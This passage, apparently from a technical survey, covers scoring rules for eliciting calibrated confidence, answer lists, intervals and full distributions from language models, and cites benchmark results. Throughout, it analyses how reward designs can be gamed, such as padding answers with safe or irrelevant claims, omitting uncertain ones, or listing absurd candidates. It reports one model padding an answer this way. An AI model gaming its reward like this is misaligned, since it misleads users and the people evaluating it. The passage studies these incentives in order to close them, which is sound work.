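P(year) > d × P(decade),

or equivalently when the year's chance of being right, given that the decade is right, exceeds d. For 1931 that chance is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. At d = 0.7 the model should say "the 1930s", which earns 0.665 on average, compared with 0.6 for "1931". At d = 0.5 the decade earns only 0.475, so the model should name the year.

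A penalty for false claims favours vaguer answers. If a false claim loses 1 point, then even at d = 0.5 the decade earns 0.425 on average and the year only 0.2. The designer should also give the specificity bonus only to true claims. Suppose instead that naming any year earned 0.4 points and naming any decade earned 0.1, with another point for being right. A model whose best year had a 5% chance of being right and whose best decade had a 30% chance would then earn more on average by guessing the year (0.45 points) than the decade (0.40).

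In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) set a target for reliability instead of a weight on specificity. For each question, they sampled 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting with the most common answer, they added the answers closest to it in meaning until the set covered a chosen number of samples. GPT-4o then wrote a claim describing the set. Adding the closest answers first makes the set easier to describe. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the procedure adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 appeared more often.

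They used a separate set of questions with known answers to choose how many of the 100 samples a claim had to cover. A statistical test then guaranteed, with a stated probability, that the error rate on similar questions would be below the target. The guarantee applies to the average error rate across questions, so an individual claim can be far more or less reliable than the target.

One question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born. The most specific answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine". The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" was right. When its claims were vague enough, the small model made fewer errors on SimpleQA than GPT-4o did with specific answers. The grader accepted any relevant claim consistent with the reference answer, so fewer errors does not mean that the small model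 knew more. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information the claims added to the question, and found that this fell steadily as the claims became more reliable.

The claims did not always match the sets they were meant to describe. One of the researchers checked 53 claims by hand and marked which of the sampled answers each one allowed. About 81% of the allowed answers were in the intended set, and the claims allowed about 91% of the answers in that set.

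### Lists with probabilities

A list can name the alternatives that a vague claim leaves unstated. If the designer fixes the options in advance, the Brier and log scores extend directly. For a report that gives option i the probability qᵢ, the Brier loss is the sum of the squared gaps (qᵢ − xᵢ)², where xᵢ is 1 for the option that turns out to be right and 0 for the others. These are the expected losses for four reports on the bridge, when the belief is 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%:

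| 1931 | 1932 | 1930 | Something else | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | **0.565** | **1.03** |
| 63% | 26% | 11% | 0% | 0.569 | infinite |
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 0.701 | 1.36 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.750 | 1.39 |

The second report leaves out "something else" and scales up the other probabilities. The Brier score penalizes this only slightly, but the expected penalty under the log score is infinite, because the report assigns zero probability to an outcome with a 5% chance.

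Both scores fail if the model chooses which years to list. It could name three absurd years, put 100% on "something else" and have a loss of zero. This is the same trick as answering "the year 3000, 0%", and the solution is similar. "Something else" should earn no credit of its own. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) takes this approach for a single guess. It treats every unnamed answer as having a stated probability of 0, applies the Brier score to all possible answers and adds a constant, which gives exactly RLCR's reward. The paper leaves reports with several guesses to future work, but the same calculation gives a score for them:

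2q − Q if a named answer with stated probability q is right, and −Q if none is,

where Q is the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. For the honest list of three years, Q is 0.4325. The score is therefore about 0.77 if 1931 is right, 0.07 if 1932 is right, −0.23 if 1930 is right and −0.43 if none of them is. This is the sum of RLCR's rewards for the three candidates, so the model does best to state each one's true probability and, if the length is limited, to name the most likely ones. The incentive to mention unlikely candidates is weak, since 1930 adds only 0.01 on average.

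For the log score, the designer can divide the probability of "something else" equally among all the unnamed answers. If there are 100 possible years, the honest list then scores −1.26 on average, while a list of three absurd years with 100% on "something else" scores −4.57. This requires the designer to know roughly how many answers are possible.

A scoring rule must not reward the same answer twice. If a model could list "1931" and "the year 1931" separately at 60% each, it would earn 0.36 for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* removes the whole reward if two answers match after standardising the text, but this check could miss synonyms like "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".

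That paper trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers with a confidence for each. The reward was the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. With three answers, each one's Brier penalty is a third of RLCR's, so the reward also favours the three most likely answers and their true probabilities. The researchers compared the lists with three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR:

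| | Right answers found per question | Accuracy of one answer | Calibration error of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis, separate answers | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Medical diagnosis, list | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, separate answers | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, list | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |

Lists included more right answers on both tests, and for diagnosis they used less than half as much text. But the first diagnosis on the list was right less often than the single-answer model's diagnosis. On HotpotQA, calibration was much worse. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was on its list less than 30% of the time. The reward favoured lower totals, but training did not remove this tendency.

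Models may need an explicit option for the probability that none of their listed answers is correct. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list all plausible answers, add "None of the above" for open-ended questions, and assign probabilities that add up to 1. When they removed "None of the above" from the prompt, the calibration error of an untrained Qwen3-4B on open-ended questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50. They also trained the model with three kinds of report. On open-ended questions, the calibration error was 0.25 with a single confidence, 0.15 with two candidates and 0.09 with a full list, while accuracy was about the same for all three.

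Their reward, based on RLCR, scores only the top answer and assigns −1 if the probabilities don't add up to 1. It therefore gives the model a reason to state the top probability honestly but not the others. For example, "1931, 60%; 1932, 25%; none of the above, 15%" scores the same as "1931, 60%; 1850, 40%". Listing alternatives seems to have helped the models judge their top answer, but a designer who wants to use the other probabilities should score them too.

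### Lists without probabilities

A scoring rule can elicit some lists without asking the model to state probabilities. If the designer wants every answer whose probability exceeds t, the rule can add 1 − t for each listed answer that is right and subtract t for each one that is wrong. Listing an answer with probability p then changes the score by p − t on average, so the model should include it exactly when p is above t. For the bridge, the model should list only 1931 at t = 0.3, add 1932 at t = 0.2, and also add 1930 at t = 0.08. An empty list is an abstention. To elicit the three most likely answers, the designer can fix the list's length at three and give 1 point if it contains the right answer.

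A user might prefer the shortest list that has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer. No score can elicit this list, even though it passes the mixture test (a list that is correct under two beliefs is also correct under any mixture of them). The proof that no score can elicit it needs only three possible answers, A, B and C.

When A is the most likely answer, the correct list is A alone if P(A) is at least 90%. If P(A) is just below 90%, the list should also include whichever of B and C is more likely. The expected score of "A" minus that of "A or B" is linear in the probabilities and must be zero where P(A) is 90%, so it equals a × (P(A) − 0.9) for some number a. Likewise, the expected score of "A" minus that of "A or C" equals b × (P(A) − 0.9) for some number b. The expected score of "A or B" minus that of "A or C" is therefore (b − a) × (P(A) − 0.9), which depends only on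 P(A). But if A has an 85% chance, the correct list is "A or B" when B has 10% and C has 5%, and "A or C" when B has 5% and C has 10%. Since P(A) is the same in both cases, no scoring rule can give the correct list the higher expected score in both.

The list that a threshold score rewards can differ greatly from the list that a coverage target requires. Suppose one answer has an 85% chance of being correct and 15 others have 1% each. A list with 90% coverage needs six answers, while a list with a 5% threshold includes only one. A designer who needs a coverage target can have the model state probabilities for enough candidates, score those probabilities, and have a program build the list from them.

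### Many claims in one text

A biography or a medical summary may contain dozens of claims, and the model chooses how many to make. Suppose a text makes three claims whose chances of being right are 99%, 90% and 60%. If the score is the share of claims that are right, the text's expected score is 0.83. Leaving out the 60% claim raises the expected score to 0.945. Keeping that claim and adding ten others at 99% each raises it to 0.953. The model can therefore improve its score either by omitting uncertain claims or by padding the text with safe ones.

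In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a model trained with a reward only for the share of its claims that were correct wrote shorter and less detailed answers. A model can still pad its answers if the reward also counts correct facts. In one early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that it had few details about him, and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

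Their reward has three parts. For a text with T claims, of which F are supported by web searches, it is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ if a judge prefers the text to the original model's answer.

In the first part, the threshold for including a claim depends on the claims already made. Adding a claim raises this part's expected value only if the claim's chance of being right exceeds the current value of F/(T + 1). If all 20 claims so far are right, the next one needs a chance above 95%. If only 10 are right, 48% is enough. The more accurate the text so far, the stronger the incentive to leave out a risky claim. The second part offsets this by rewarding additional facts, and the third discourages irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues reported that the share of false claims fell by 23 percentage points on average across six tests, while the number of correct facts rose by 23%.

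Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, reproduced this method and four others. In their version of Chen and colleagues' training, the share of correct claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of correct facts fell. They used a tenth of the original training steps, so this result does not rule out the published gains. But 36% of the biographies by the model they trained with this reward contained true claims irrelevant to the question. When they applied all five methods to the same starting model, none was significantly better than the untrained model, apart from two results on long texts. Irrelevant claims also raise scores on standard measures of factual accuracy. Excluding them lowered the share of correct claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

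Counting claims does not solve the problem either. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model avoided errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. Rewarding it for matching the original model's number of claims made its answers longer but less accurate.

A reward can discourage omissions by using a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both coverage of such a checklist and the truth of the claims, and bases the checklist on facts that the original model could already state correctly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) points out that rewarding coverage alone would not penalize padding. Its reward is a harmonic mean of coverage and the share of statements that are both correct and necessary, so it is low if either number is low. If the two count equally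 and each correct claim covers one point on the checklist, adding a claim raises the expected reward when its chance of being right is more than half the current reward. At a reward of 0.67, a model would therefore gain by adding any claim with more than about a 33% chance of being right, a threshold that may be too low for a medical summary.

If the model states a confidence for each claim, it can include a risky claim and label it as risky. Adding up RLCR's reward over the claims makes this worthwhile, since the 60% claim adds 0.36 on average instead of lowering the score. But it also increases the reward for padding, since each safe fact adds about 0.98. To discourage padding, the designer can weight each claim's reward by its relevance, with zero weight for claims that don't help answer the question. The weight must not depend on whether the claim is true. If false claims had zero weight,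 they would not lower the reward, and the model would maximize its reward by stating 100% confidence in every claim.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence. Their main reward is a log score averaged over the sentences. Like other proper scores with no bonus for being right, this average would on its own favour sentences that are certain to be true or certain to be false. They do not penalise sentences just for being false, and expect the model to give false ones low confidence. To keep the text useful, they add smaller rewards for informativeness and format.

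They also tested the models on existing texts, where the models only had to add confidences. The models then couldn't omit claims or add padding, so a strictly proper score for each sentence rewards honest confidence without any reward or penalty for content.

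## Intervals and full distributions for numerical answers

When an answer is a number, such as how many days late a repair will finish, a model can show its uncertainty by giving a range. Suppose the model is asked for a range that is right 80% of the time and gets a point whenever the range contains the outcome. It then scores highest by giving the widest range the format allows. Rewarding the model for keeping its *coverage*, the share of ranges that contain the outcome, close to 80% over many questions also fails. The model can reach exactly 80% by giving the whole number line on 80% of the questions and an empty range on the rest, but a reader learns nothing about the delay from any of these ranges.

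A useful score therefore also needs a charge for width, and the size of that charge determines which range is best.

### Two quantiles make an interval

The loss that elicits the 90% quantile, 0.1 for each day too high and 0.9 for each day too low, is one case of the *quantile loss*, also called the pinball loss. For a quantile at level τ, it is

(1 − τ)(r − y) if the outcome y is at or below the report r, and

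τ(y − r) if y is above r.

The argument for the 90% quantile also works for any level τ. If F(r) is the probability that the outcome is at most r, raising r slightly changes the expected loss at the rate (1 − τ)F(r) − τ(1 − F(r)) = F(r) − τ, which is zero when r is the τ quantile.

An 80% interval can run from the 10% quantile, l, to the 90% quantile, u. If the outcome is inside the interval, the two quantile losses add up to 0.1(u − l). If it is below l, they add up to 0.1(u − l) + (l − y), and the formula for outcomes above u is similar. Multiplying by 10 gives

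(u − l) + 10 × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

This is the *Winkler loss*, which Robert Winkler published in 1972. For an interval with coverage 1 − α, the multiplier is 2/α, so it is 20 at 90% and 200 at 99%.

Suppose the model thinks every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. These are the expected losses for five reports:

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected loss |
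|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 90 | 80% | 80 | 10 | **90** |
| 0 to 80 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0 to 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 to 75 | 50% | 50 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 50 to 50 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 250 |

The interval from 0 to 80 has the right coverage and the same width as the best one, but it scores worse because all its misses are on one side, where they can be large.

A designer can apply any strictly increasing function to both endpoints and the outcome before computing the loss, and the result will still elicit the same interval. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the Winkler loss is essentially the only choice that treats misses on both sides alike and stays the same when both endpoints and the outcome shift by the same amount. The second property is not always desirable, because if a set of questions mixes city populations with percentages, the populations will dominate the average loss.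 Taking logarithms first gives a range of 10 to 20 the same width as one of 10 million to 20 million. However, this works only for positive numbers, and a lower bound of zero makes the width infinite.

When outcomes are whole numbers, an honest model's 80% intervals can cover more than 80% of them, so a test for exact 80% coverage could wrongly fail the model. Suppose a repair will be 0, 1, 2 or 3 days late with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected Winkler loss of 3, so an honest model could report any of them, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%.

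### Intervals that no score can elicit

The interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles is *equal-tailed*, meaning that the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of it. A designer might not care about the tails and want to accept any interval with 80% coverage. No score can elicit that, as two beliefs about a delay show:

| Delay | First belief | Second belief | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
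| 0 to 5 days | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 5 to 10 days | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| 10 to 15 days | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| 15 to 20 days | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| *Coverage of "0 to 10"* | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| *Coverage of "5 to 15"* | 90% | 70% | 80% |

"0 to 10" is correct under both beliefs, so it must get the best possible expected score under both. "5 to 15" is wrong under the second belief, so it must score worse there, and it can't score better under the first. Its expected score under the mixture is therefore worse than that of "0 to 10". But both intervals have 80% coverage under the mixture, so the designer wants them to score equally. Brehmer and Gneiting use this argument for intervals with exactly the required coverage, and it also works if the designer accepts 80% or more.

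Fissler and colleagues prove the second case by a different route. They show that a score can elicit the complete set of intervals with at least 80% coverage. For every interval the model includes in its set, the program adds 0.2 if the interval contains the outcome and subtracts 0.8 if it doesn't, then averages over all intervals with suitable weights. The model does best to include exactly the intervals with at least an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The score for listing every answer above a threshold creates the same incentive.

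They then prove that a property of this kind cannot be elicitable both as a complete set and as a single correct member. Suppose every interval that is correct under belief q is also correct under belief p, along with some others. If a score could elicit a single correct interval, then by the mixture test, only intervals correct under both beliefs, which are q's, would be correct under any mixture of p and q. Adding even a small amount of q to p would then change the complete set abruptly. Expected scores change gradually, so no score could elicit the complete set both before and after that change. Since a score exists for the complete set, none can exist for a single interval.

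A model could also be asked for the shortest interval with 80% coverage, which can differ a lot from the equal-tailed one when its belief is lopsided. If the belief about a delay is an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, the equal-tailed interval runs from 1.1 to 23.0 days and excludes the shortest delays, which are the most likely. The interval from 0 to 16.1 days has the same coverage and is almost 6 days shorter.

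For continuous outcomes, the shortest interval passes the mixture test, but in general no score can elicit it. Suppose a belief gives 80% to a delay of 0 to 1 day and 20% to a delay of 9 to 10 days, with the probability spread evenly within each range. The shortest 80% interval is 0 to 1. A second belief has half of that 80% on delays of 1 to 2 days instead, so its shortest 80% interval is 0 to 2. If the model mixes even 1% of the second belief into the first, "0 to 1" covers only 79.6%, and the correct report becomes "0 to 2". But if "0 to 1" has a better expected score than "0 to 2" under the first belief, it still does after a small enough change to that belief. Both papers use an example of this type, which comes from Frongillo and Kash.

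This result does not cover every kind of belief. If a belief is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same, so the Winkler loss elicits both. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether any score elicits the shortest interval when every belief has positive density at every value, as mixtures of bell curves do.

People often write numerical uncertainty as an estimate plus or minus a margin, such as "12 days, give or take 5". Suppose the estimate has to be the mean or median and the margin has to give 80% coverage. Fissler and colleagues show that, under broad conditions, no score with a smoothly varying expected value (twice differentiable, in their proof) can elicit this pair, and they conjecture that no other score can either. If the designer fixes the centre in advance, the margin is the 80% quantile of the distance between the outcome and the centre,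 and the quantile loss elicits it.

A designer can also fix the interval's length and ask the model where to place it. A score of 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise elicits the interval the model considers most likely to contain the outcome, because the expected score is the interval's coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only score that elicits such an interval. The interval shows where the outcome probably lies, but its length doesn't show how unsure the model is, because the designer chose it.

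### What to ask for

| Request | Elicitable? | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed 80% interval | Yes | Winkler loss |
| Any interval with 80% coverage | No | Ask for the equal-tailed one |
| Shortest 80% interval | Not in general | Compute it from a full distribution |
| Mean or median, with an 80% margin | Not by a smooth score | Compute it from a full distribution |
| Most likely interval of fixed length | Yes | 1 point if it contains the outcome |

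In most cases, a designer should ask directly for two quantiles, the number the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below and the number it has a 10% chance of exceeding. A request for "an 80% range" doesn't specify how to split the remaining 20% between the tails, so the model would have to infer from the score which range the designer wants. If overruns matter more than early finishes, the designer can ask for other quantiles, such as the 15% and 95% levels, and score each answer with the quantile loss for its level.

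### Scoring a full distribution

A full distribution lets a reader answer more questions than any interval does. The model can report one as a series of quantiles, as probabilities for a set of bins, or as a standard curve with its parameters. Two strictly proper scores are commonly used for full distributions.

The log score for a continuous outcome is the logarithm of the density that the report gives to the value that occurs. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is usually a loss:

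∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the reported probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Each value of z poses a yes-or-no question, "will the outcome be at most z?", and the integral adds up the Brier losses for all of them. Reporting the true probability is best for each question, so reporting the true distribution is best overall. The CRPS also equals twice the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1. For a report of a single number, it is simply the absolute error.

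The table compares four reports under the earlier belief that all values from 0 to 100 are equally likely. The last column gives the score for the 80% interval of each reported distribution.

| Reported distribution | Expected CRPS | Expected log loss | Expected Winkler loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 100 | **16.7** | **4.6** | **90** |
| 90% on 25 to 75, 10% outside | 18.0 | 5.1 | 122 |
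| Even from 25 to 75 | 18.8 | infinite | 130 |
| Exactly 50 | 25.0 | infinite | 250 |

All three losses favour the honest report, but they penalise errors differently. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome. Suppose two reports each put 20% on a delay of 40 days, with the remaining 80% on 41 days in the first report and on 400 days in the second. If the delay turns out to be 40 days, their log scores are the same, but the CRPS is 0.64 for the first report and about 230 for the second.

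The CRPS, however, gives little incentive to report rare disasters. If a model believes there is a 99% chance of no delay and a 1% chance of a 100-day delay, an honest report has an expected CRPS of 0.99. Reporting a 100% chance of no delay raises this only to 1.00, but makes the expected log loss infinite. A designer who cares about extreme outcomes should therefore use the log score, or add a quantile loss at a level such as 99.5%.

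The log score also has practical problems. If an outcome has a positive chance of being exactly 0, a model can raise its score without limit by reporting an ever thinner spike at 0. Bins of fixed width prevent this. The log score can also give infinite losses, which are awkward in training. One remedy is to treat any probability below some floor as equal to the floor. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, notes that the log score is then no longer exactly proper. With a floor of 1%, a model that gives an event a 2% chance has an expected log loss of 0.098 if it reports 2%, but 0.092 if it reports 0%. The paper's main experiments use the Brier score.

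Once the model has an incentive to report its full probability distribution, a program can compute from it the variance, the shortest interval, an estimate with a margin, or the chance of missing a deadline.

The format must be able to express the belief, however. Suppose the model can report only a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. Apart from a constant, its expected log loss is

log s + ((m − μ)² + v)/(2s²),

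where μ and v are the mean and variance of its belief. This is lowest when m = μ and s² = v, so the model reports the right mean and variance even if its belief isn't bell-shaped. An interval taken from the curve may still be wrong. For the exponential delay with a mean of 10 days, the curve's 80% interval runs from −2.8 to 22.8 days, which includes impossible negative delays and has a coverage of about 90%.

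A model can report a series of quantiles without committing to a shape for the distribution. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of the epidemic, and the M5 forecasting competition both used this format. If the quantile levels come in symmetric pairs, each pair forms an equal-tailed interval, and the designer can average the intervals' Winkler losses.

### Models' intervals are too narrow

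Tests in 2025 and 2026 consistently found that language models' intervals contained the outcome less often than their stated confidence levels implied. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked three small commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, for intervals at several confidence levels on 500 estimation puzzles from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers were given as powers of ten, so 13 meant 10¹³. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time.

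Asking for more certainty hardly changed the coverage. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with two ways of improving its intervals. The first builds an interval from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers as it generates text. The second, *conformal adjustment*, uses separate questions with known answers to find how much wider the intervals need to be, then widens them all by that amount.

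| Stated level | Coverage, stated interval | Coverage, from probabilities | Winkler loss, stated | Winkler loss, from probabilities | Winkler loss, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

GPT-4o mini's internal probabilities thus contained information about its uncertainty that its stated intervals left out. Coverage alone is not enough to judge intervals. In the 90% row, using the probabilities brought coverage much closer to 90% but also raised the Winkler loss.

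Conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. It guarantees average coverage on similar questions, but it adds the same amount to every interval, regardless of how hard the question is. Losses above 100 at the 99% level, on a scale where each unit is a factor of ten, show that the adjusted intervals were still either very wide or occasionally missed the answer by a large margin.

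Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it generated its interval from only a random slice of its own distribution, containing a fixed share of the probability. This would explain why coverage levels off below 100% whatever level the prompt specifies. If the theory is right, asking the same question many times would help, because different answers would come from different slices. For an 80% interval, a program could take the 10% quantile of the lower bounds and the 90% quantile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that this method converges on the right interval under their assumptions. The theory remains a hypothesis, since coverage could level off for other reasons.

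Larger and newer models did better on real forecasts, but their 90% intervals still covered fewer than 90% of the outcomes. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models 1,000 numerical questions based on news, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% interval. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, covered 79.1% of the outcomes, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%.

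Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models covered more than 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. The models widened their intervals when their estimates were less accurate, but not by enough. Qin and Andriushchenko also computed the Winkler loss on logarithms, and the ranking changed. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly lower loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a fairly high loss and only 68% coverage.

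When the prompt asked for a range without stating a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and its loss rose from 7.3 to 11.4. More reasoning helped some models. In a version of the test with background information but no search tool, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1 did not improve overall.

An interval can miss because its centre is wrong or because it is too narrow. *CausalDS* (2026) separates these cases in a test where AI agents estimate causal effects from data. For all 12 models, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In 72% of the misses, both the estimate and the middle of the interval were within 25% of the true value, so the main fault was the interval's width. A score for intervals could correct this kind of error without improving the estimates.

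*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six leading models to state full distributions for quantities in real datasets. On average, a model's distribution was only about as useful as five samples from the data. Combining actual data with a model's distribution tended to give more accurate results than combining the data with a naive distribution.

### Training on numerical forecasts

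The models in these tests had not been trained on the score in question. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, trained models on the CRPS. Each model gives a single number, and the spread of its answers over repeated attempts serves as the distribution. A common reward for this task is minus the squared error of each answer, which elicits the mean, so a model that maximised it would give the mean every time, however uncertain it was.

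Their reward treats K answers to the same question as one report. If the answers are p₁ to p_K and the outcome is y, the group earns

−(1/K) Σ |p_k − y| + (1/2K²) Σ |p_k − p_l|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The first term rewards closeness to the outcome and the second rewards spread. Each answer's own reward is the amount by which it raises the group's score. If the outcome is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, squared error ranks 8 last. Under the group reward, 4 and 8 each earn 0.36 and 3 earns only 0.11, because 8 is the only answer above the outcome while 3 largely duplicates 4.

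The formula has a small bias towards narrow distributions. The second sum includes each answer paired with itself, which adds zero, so the average spread counts only (K − 1)/K as much as it should. Park and colleagues used 12 answers, so a model that maximised the expected reward exactly would give none in the outer 4% of either tail of its belief, and its 90% interval would cover 82.5% of outcomes. Dividing the second sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K² would remove the bias.

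In practice the method still improved calibration considerably. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. They then applied the same correction to the spread of every method's answers and measured how far the coverage of 90% intervals was from 90%:

| Training | Coverage error | Correlation with true speed ranking |
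|---|---|---|
| Imitating the right answers | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Squared error | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| CRPS | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The coverage errors are averages over five datasets, and the correlation is for one of them. Adding a bonus for less predictable output to the squared-error reward did not have the same effect, and the correlation fell to 0.52.

A model can also state a probability for each of several ranges. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict which of eight ranges a program's speedup will fall in after a change. It rewards the model for naming the right range and adds either a Brier score or a version of the CRPS that takes the order of the ranges into account. Adding a reward for the right range to a strictly proper score is safe here because both parts favour an honest report. The model can't make the outcome more predictable by choosing an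 easier answer, since the measured speedup doesn't depend on the forecast.

Much of the forecasting training so far has used yes-or-no events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score as its reward. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, report that a model of this size matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in Brier score from such training at 5–10%.

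It also warns that after enough passes through the training questions, forecasts can drift towards 0% and 100%. A strictly proper score does not prevent this, because certainty is the honest report when a model has memorised how a question turned out. That certainty may carry over to new questions where it is unjustified. Stopping training early is one remedy. Xu et al. describe a related risk, that rewarding a forecast by its single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that rationalises what happened.

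A designer also has to score responses that contain no readable forecast. The 14-billion-parameter model's training used two rules, one assigning these responses a Brier loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0.25. Even the milder rule doesn't reward the model for avoiding a forecast, because forecasting 50% every time would also lose 0.25, and an honest forecast never has a higher expected loss.

A fixed penalty is riskier for intervals, because the Winkler loss has no upper limit. If an unreadable response lost 50 points, a model that thought all values from 0 to 100 equally likely would do better to write nonsense than to report 10 to 90, which loses 90 on average. The designer can avoid this by scoring an unreadable response as if it were a fixed, wide interval. The honest interval has the lowest expected loss, so it never loses more on average than the substitute.

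## Reporting ignorance separately from chance

A model's forecast can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because the model lacks information. Suppose we tell a model that one coin is fair and that a second came from a box of trick coins, half with heads on both sides and half with tails on both sides. The honest probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. No further information could improve the forecast for the fair coin, but looking at either side of the trick coin would reveal the result of every future toss. Statisticians call the randomness of an outcome *aleatoric* uncertainty and a lack of knowledge *epistemic* uncertainty.

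Someone who bets once on the next toss wins half the time with either coin, so they don't need to know which one it is. If they can watch a toss before betting, they do need to know, because they will then always win with the trick coin but only half the time with the fair one. A doctor deciding whether to order another test faces a similar choice.

A *second-order belief*, a probability distribution over what the right probability is, captures this difference. It puts all its weight on 50% for the fair coin, but half on 0% and half on 100% for the trick coin.

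### Why one toss cannot separate the coins

Let the model report any second-order belief R, and let the designer pay S(R, 1) for heads and S(R, 0) for tails. If the right probability of heads were θ, the expected score would be θS(R, 1) + (1 − θ)S(R, 0). The model is unsure of θ, so it averages this over its second-order belief. The two payments don't depend on θ, so the result is

m S(R, 1) + (1 − m) S(R, 0),

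where m is the average of θ. Nothing else about the second-order belief affects the expected score. Since m is 0.5 for both coins, every report has the same expected score for both. If "certainly 50%" were the only best report for the fair coin, it would also be the only best report for the trick coin. No score paid on one toss can therefore make honesty the only best policy for both. The same proof works with more than two outcomes, using the average probability of each.

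An honest report can still tie for best if the designer applies the Brier score only to the average, m, but it then ties with every other report that has the same average. A model could describe every fair coin as a trick coin and get the same score. A bonus for admitting ignorance would break the tie, but it would favor reporting ignorance for both coins.

Tossing many coins once each doesn't help, because a thousand fair coins and a thousand coins from the box would both give about 500 heads.

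### What second-order losses reward

Researchers have nevertheless trained neural networks to output second-order beliefs on data with one label per example, an approach often called evidential deep learning. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) analysed two kinds of loss used for this.

One kind averages an ordinary loss over the probabilities in the reported belief. With the Brier loss, the result for a report with mean m and variance v is (m − y)² + v when the outcome is y. The v term penalises any admission of ignorance. For the trick coin, the honest report has a variance of 0.25 and an average loss of 0.5, while the loss for "certainly 50%" is 0.25. Bengs and colleagues prove that under the Brier and log losses the best report always assigns certainty to a single probability, even after only a few tosses.

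The other kind adds a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a belief spread evenly between 0% and 100%. This prevents the collapse, but λ then determines how much ignorance the model reports. If the penalty applies to every toss and the ordinary loss is the Brier loss, the best report is a bell curve around m with a variance of about λ/2. At λ = 0.02, a model that knows a coin is fair and a model with the trick coin should both report the same curve, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At λ = 0.0002, both should report a standard deviation of 1 point.

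In their simulations, reported ignorance did shrink as one coin was tossed more often, in a pattern that fits a penalty applied once to the whole set of tosses. The table shows the average entropy of the best report for a fair coin, on a scale where 0 means one exact probability and 9.97 means an even spread:

| λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
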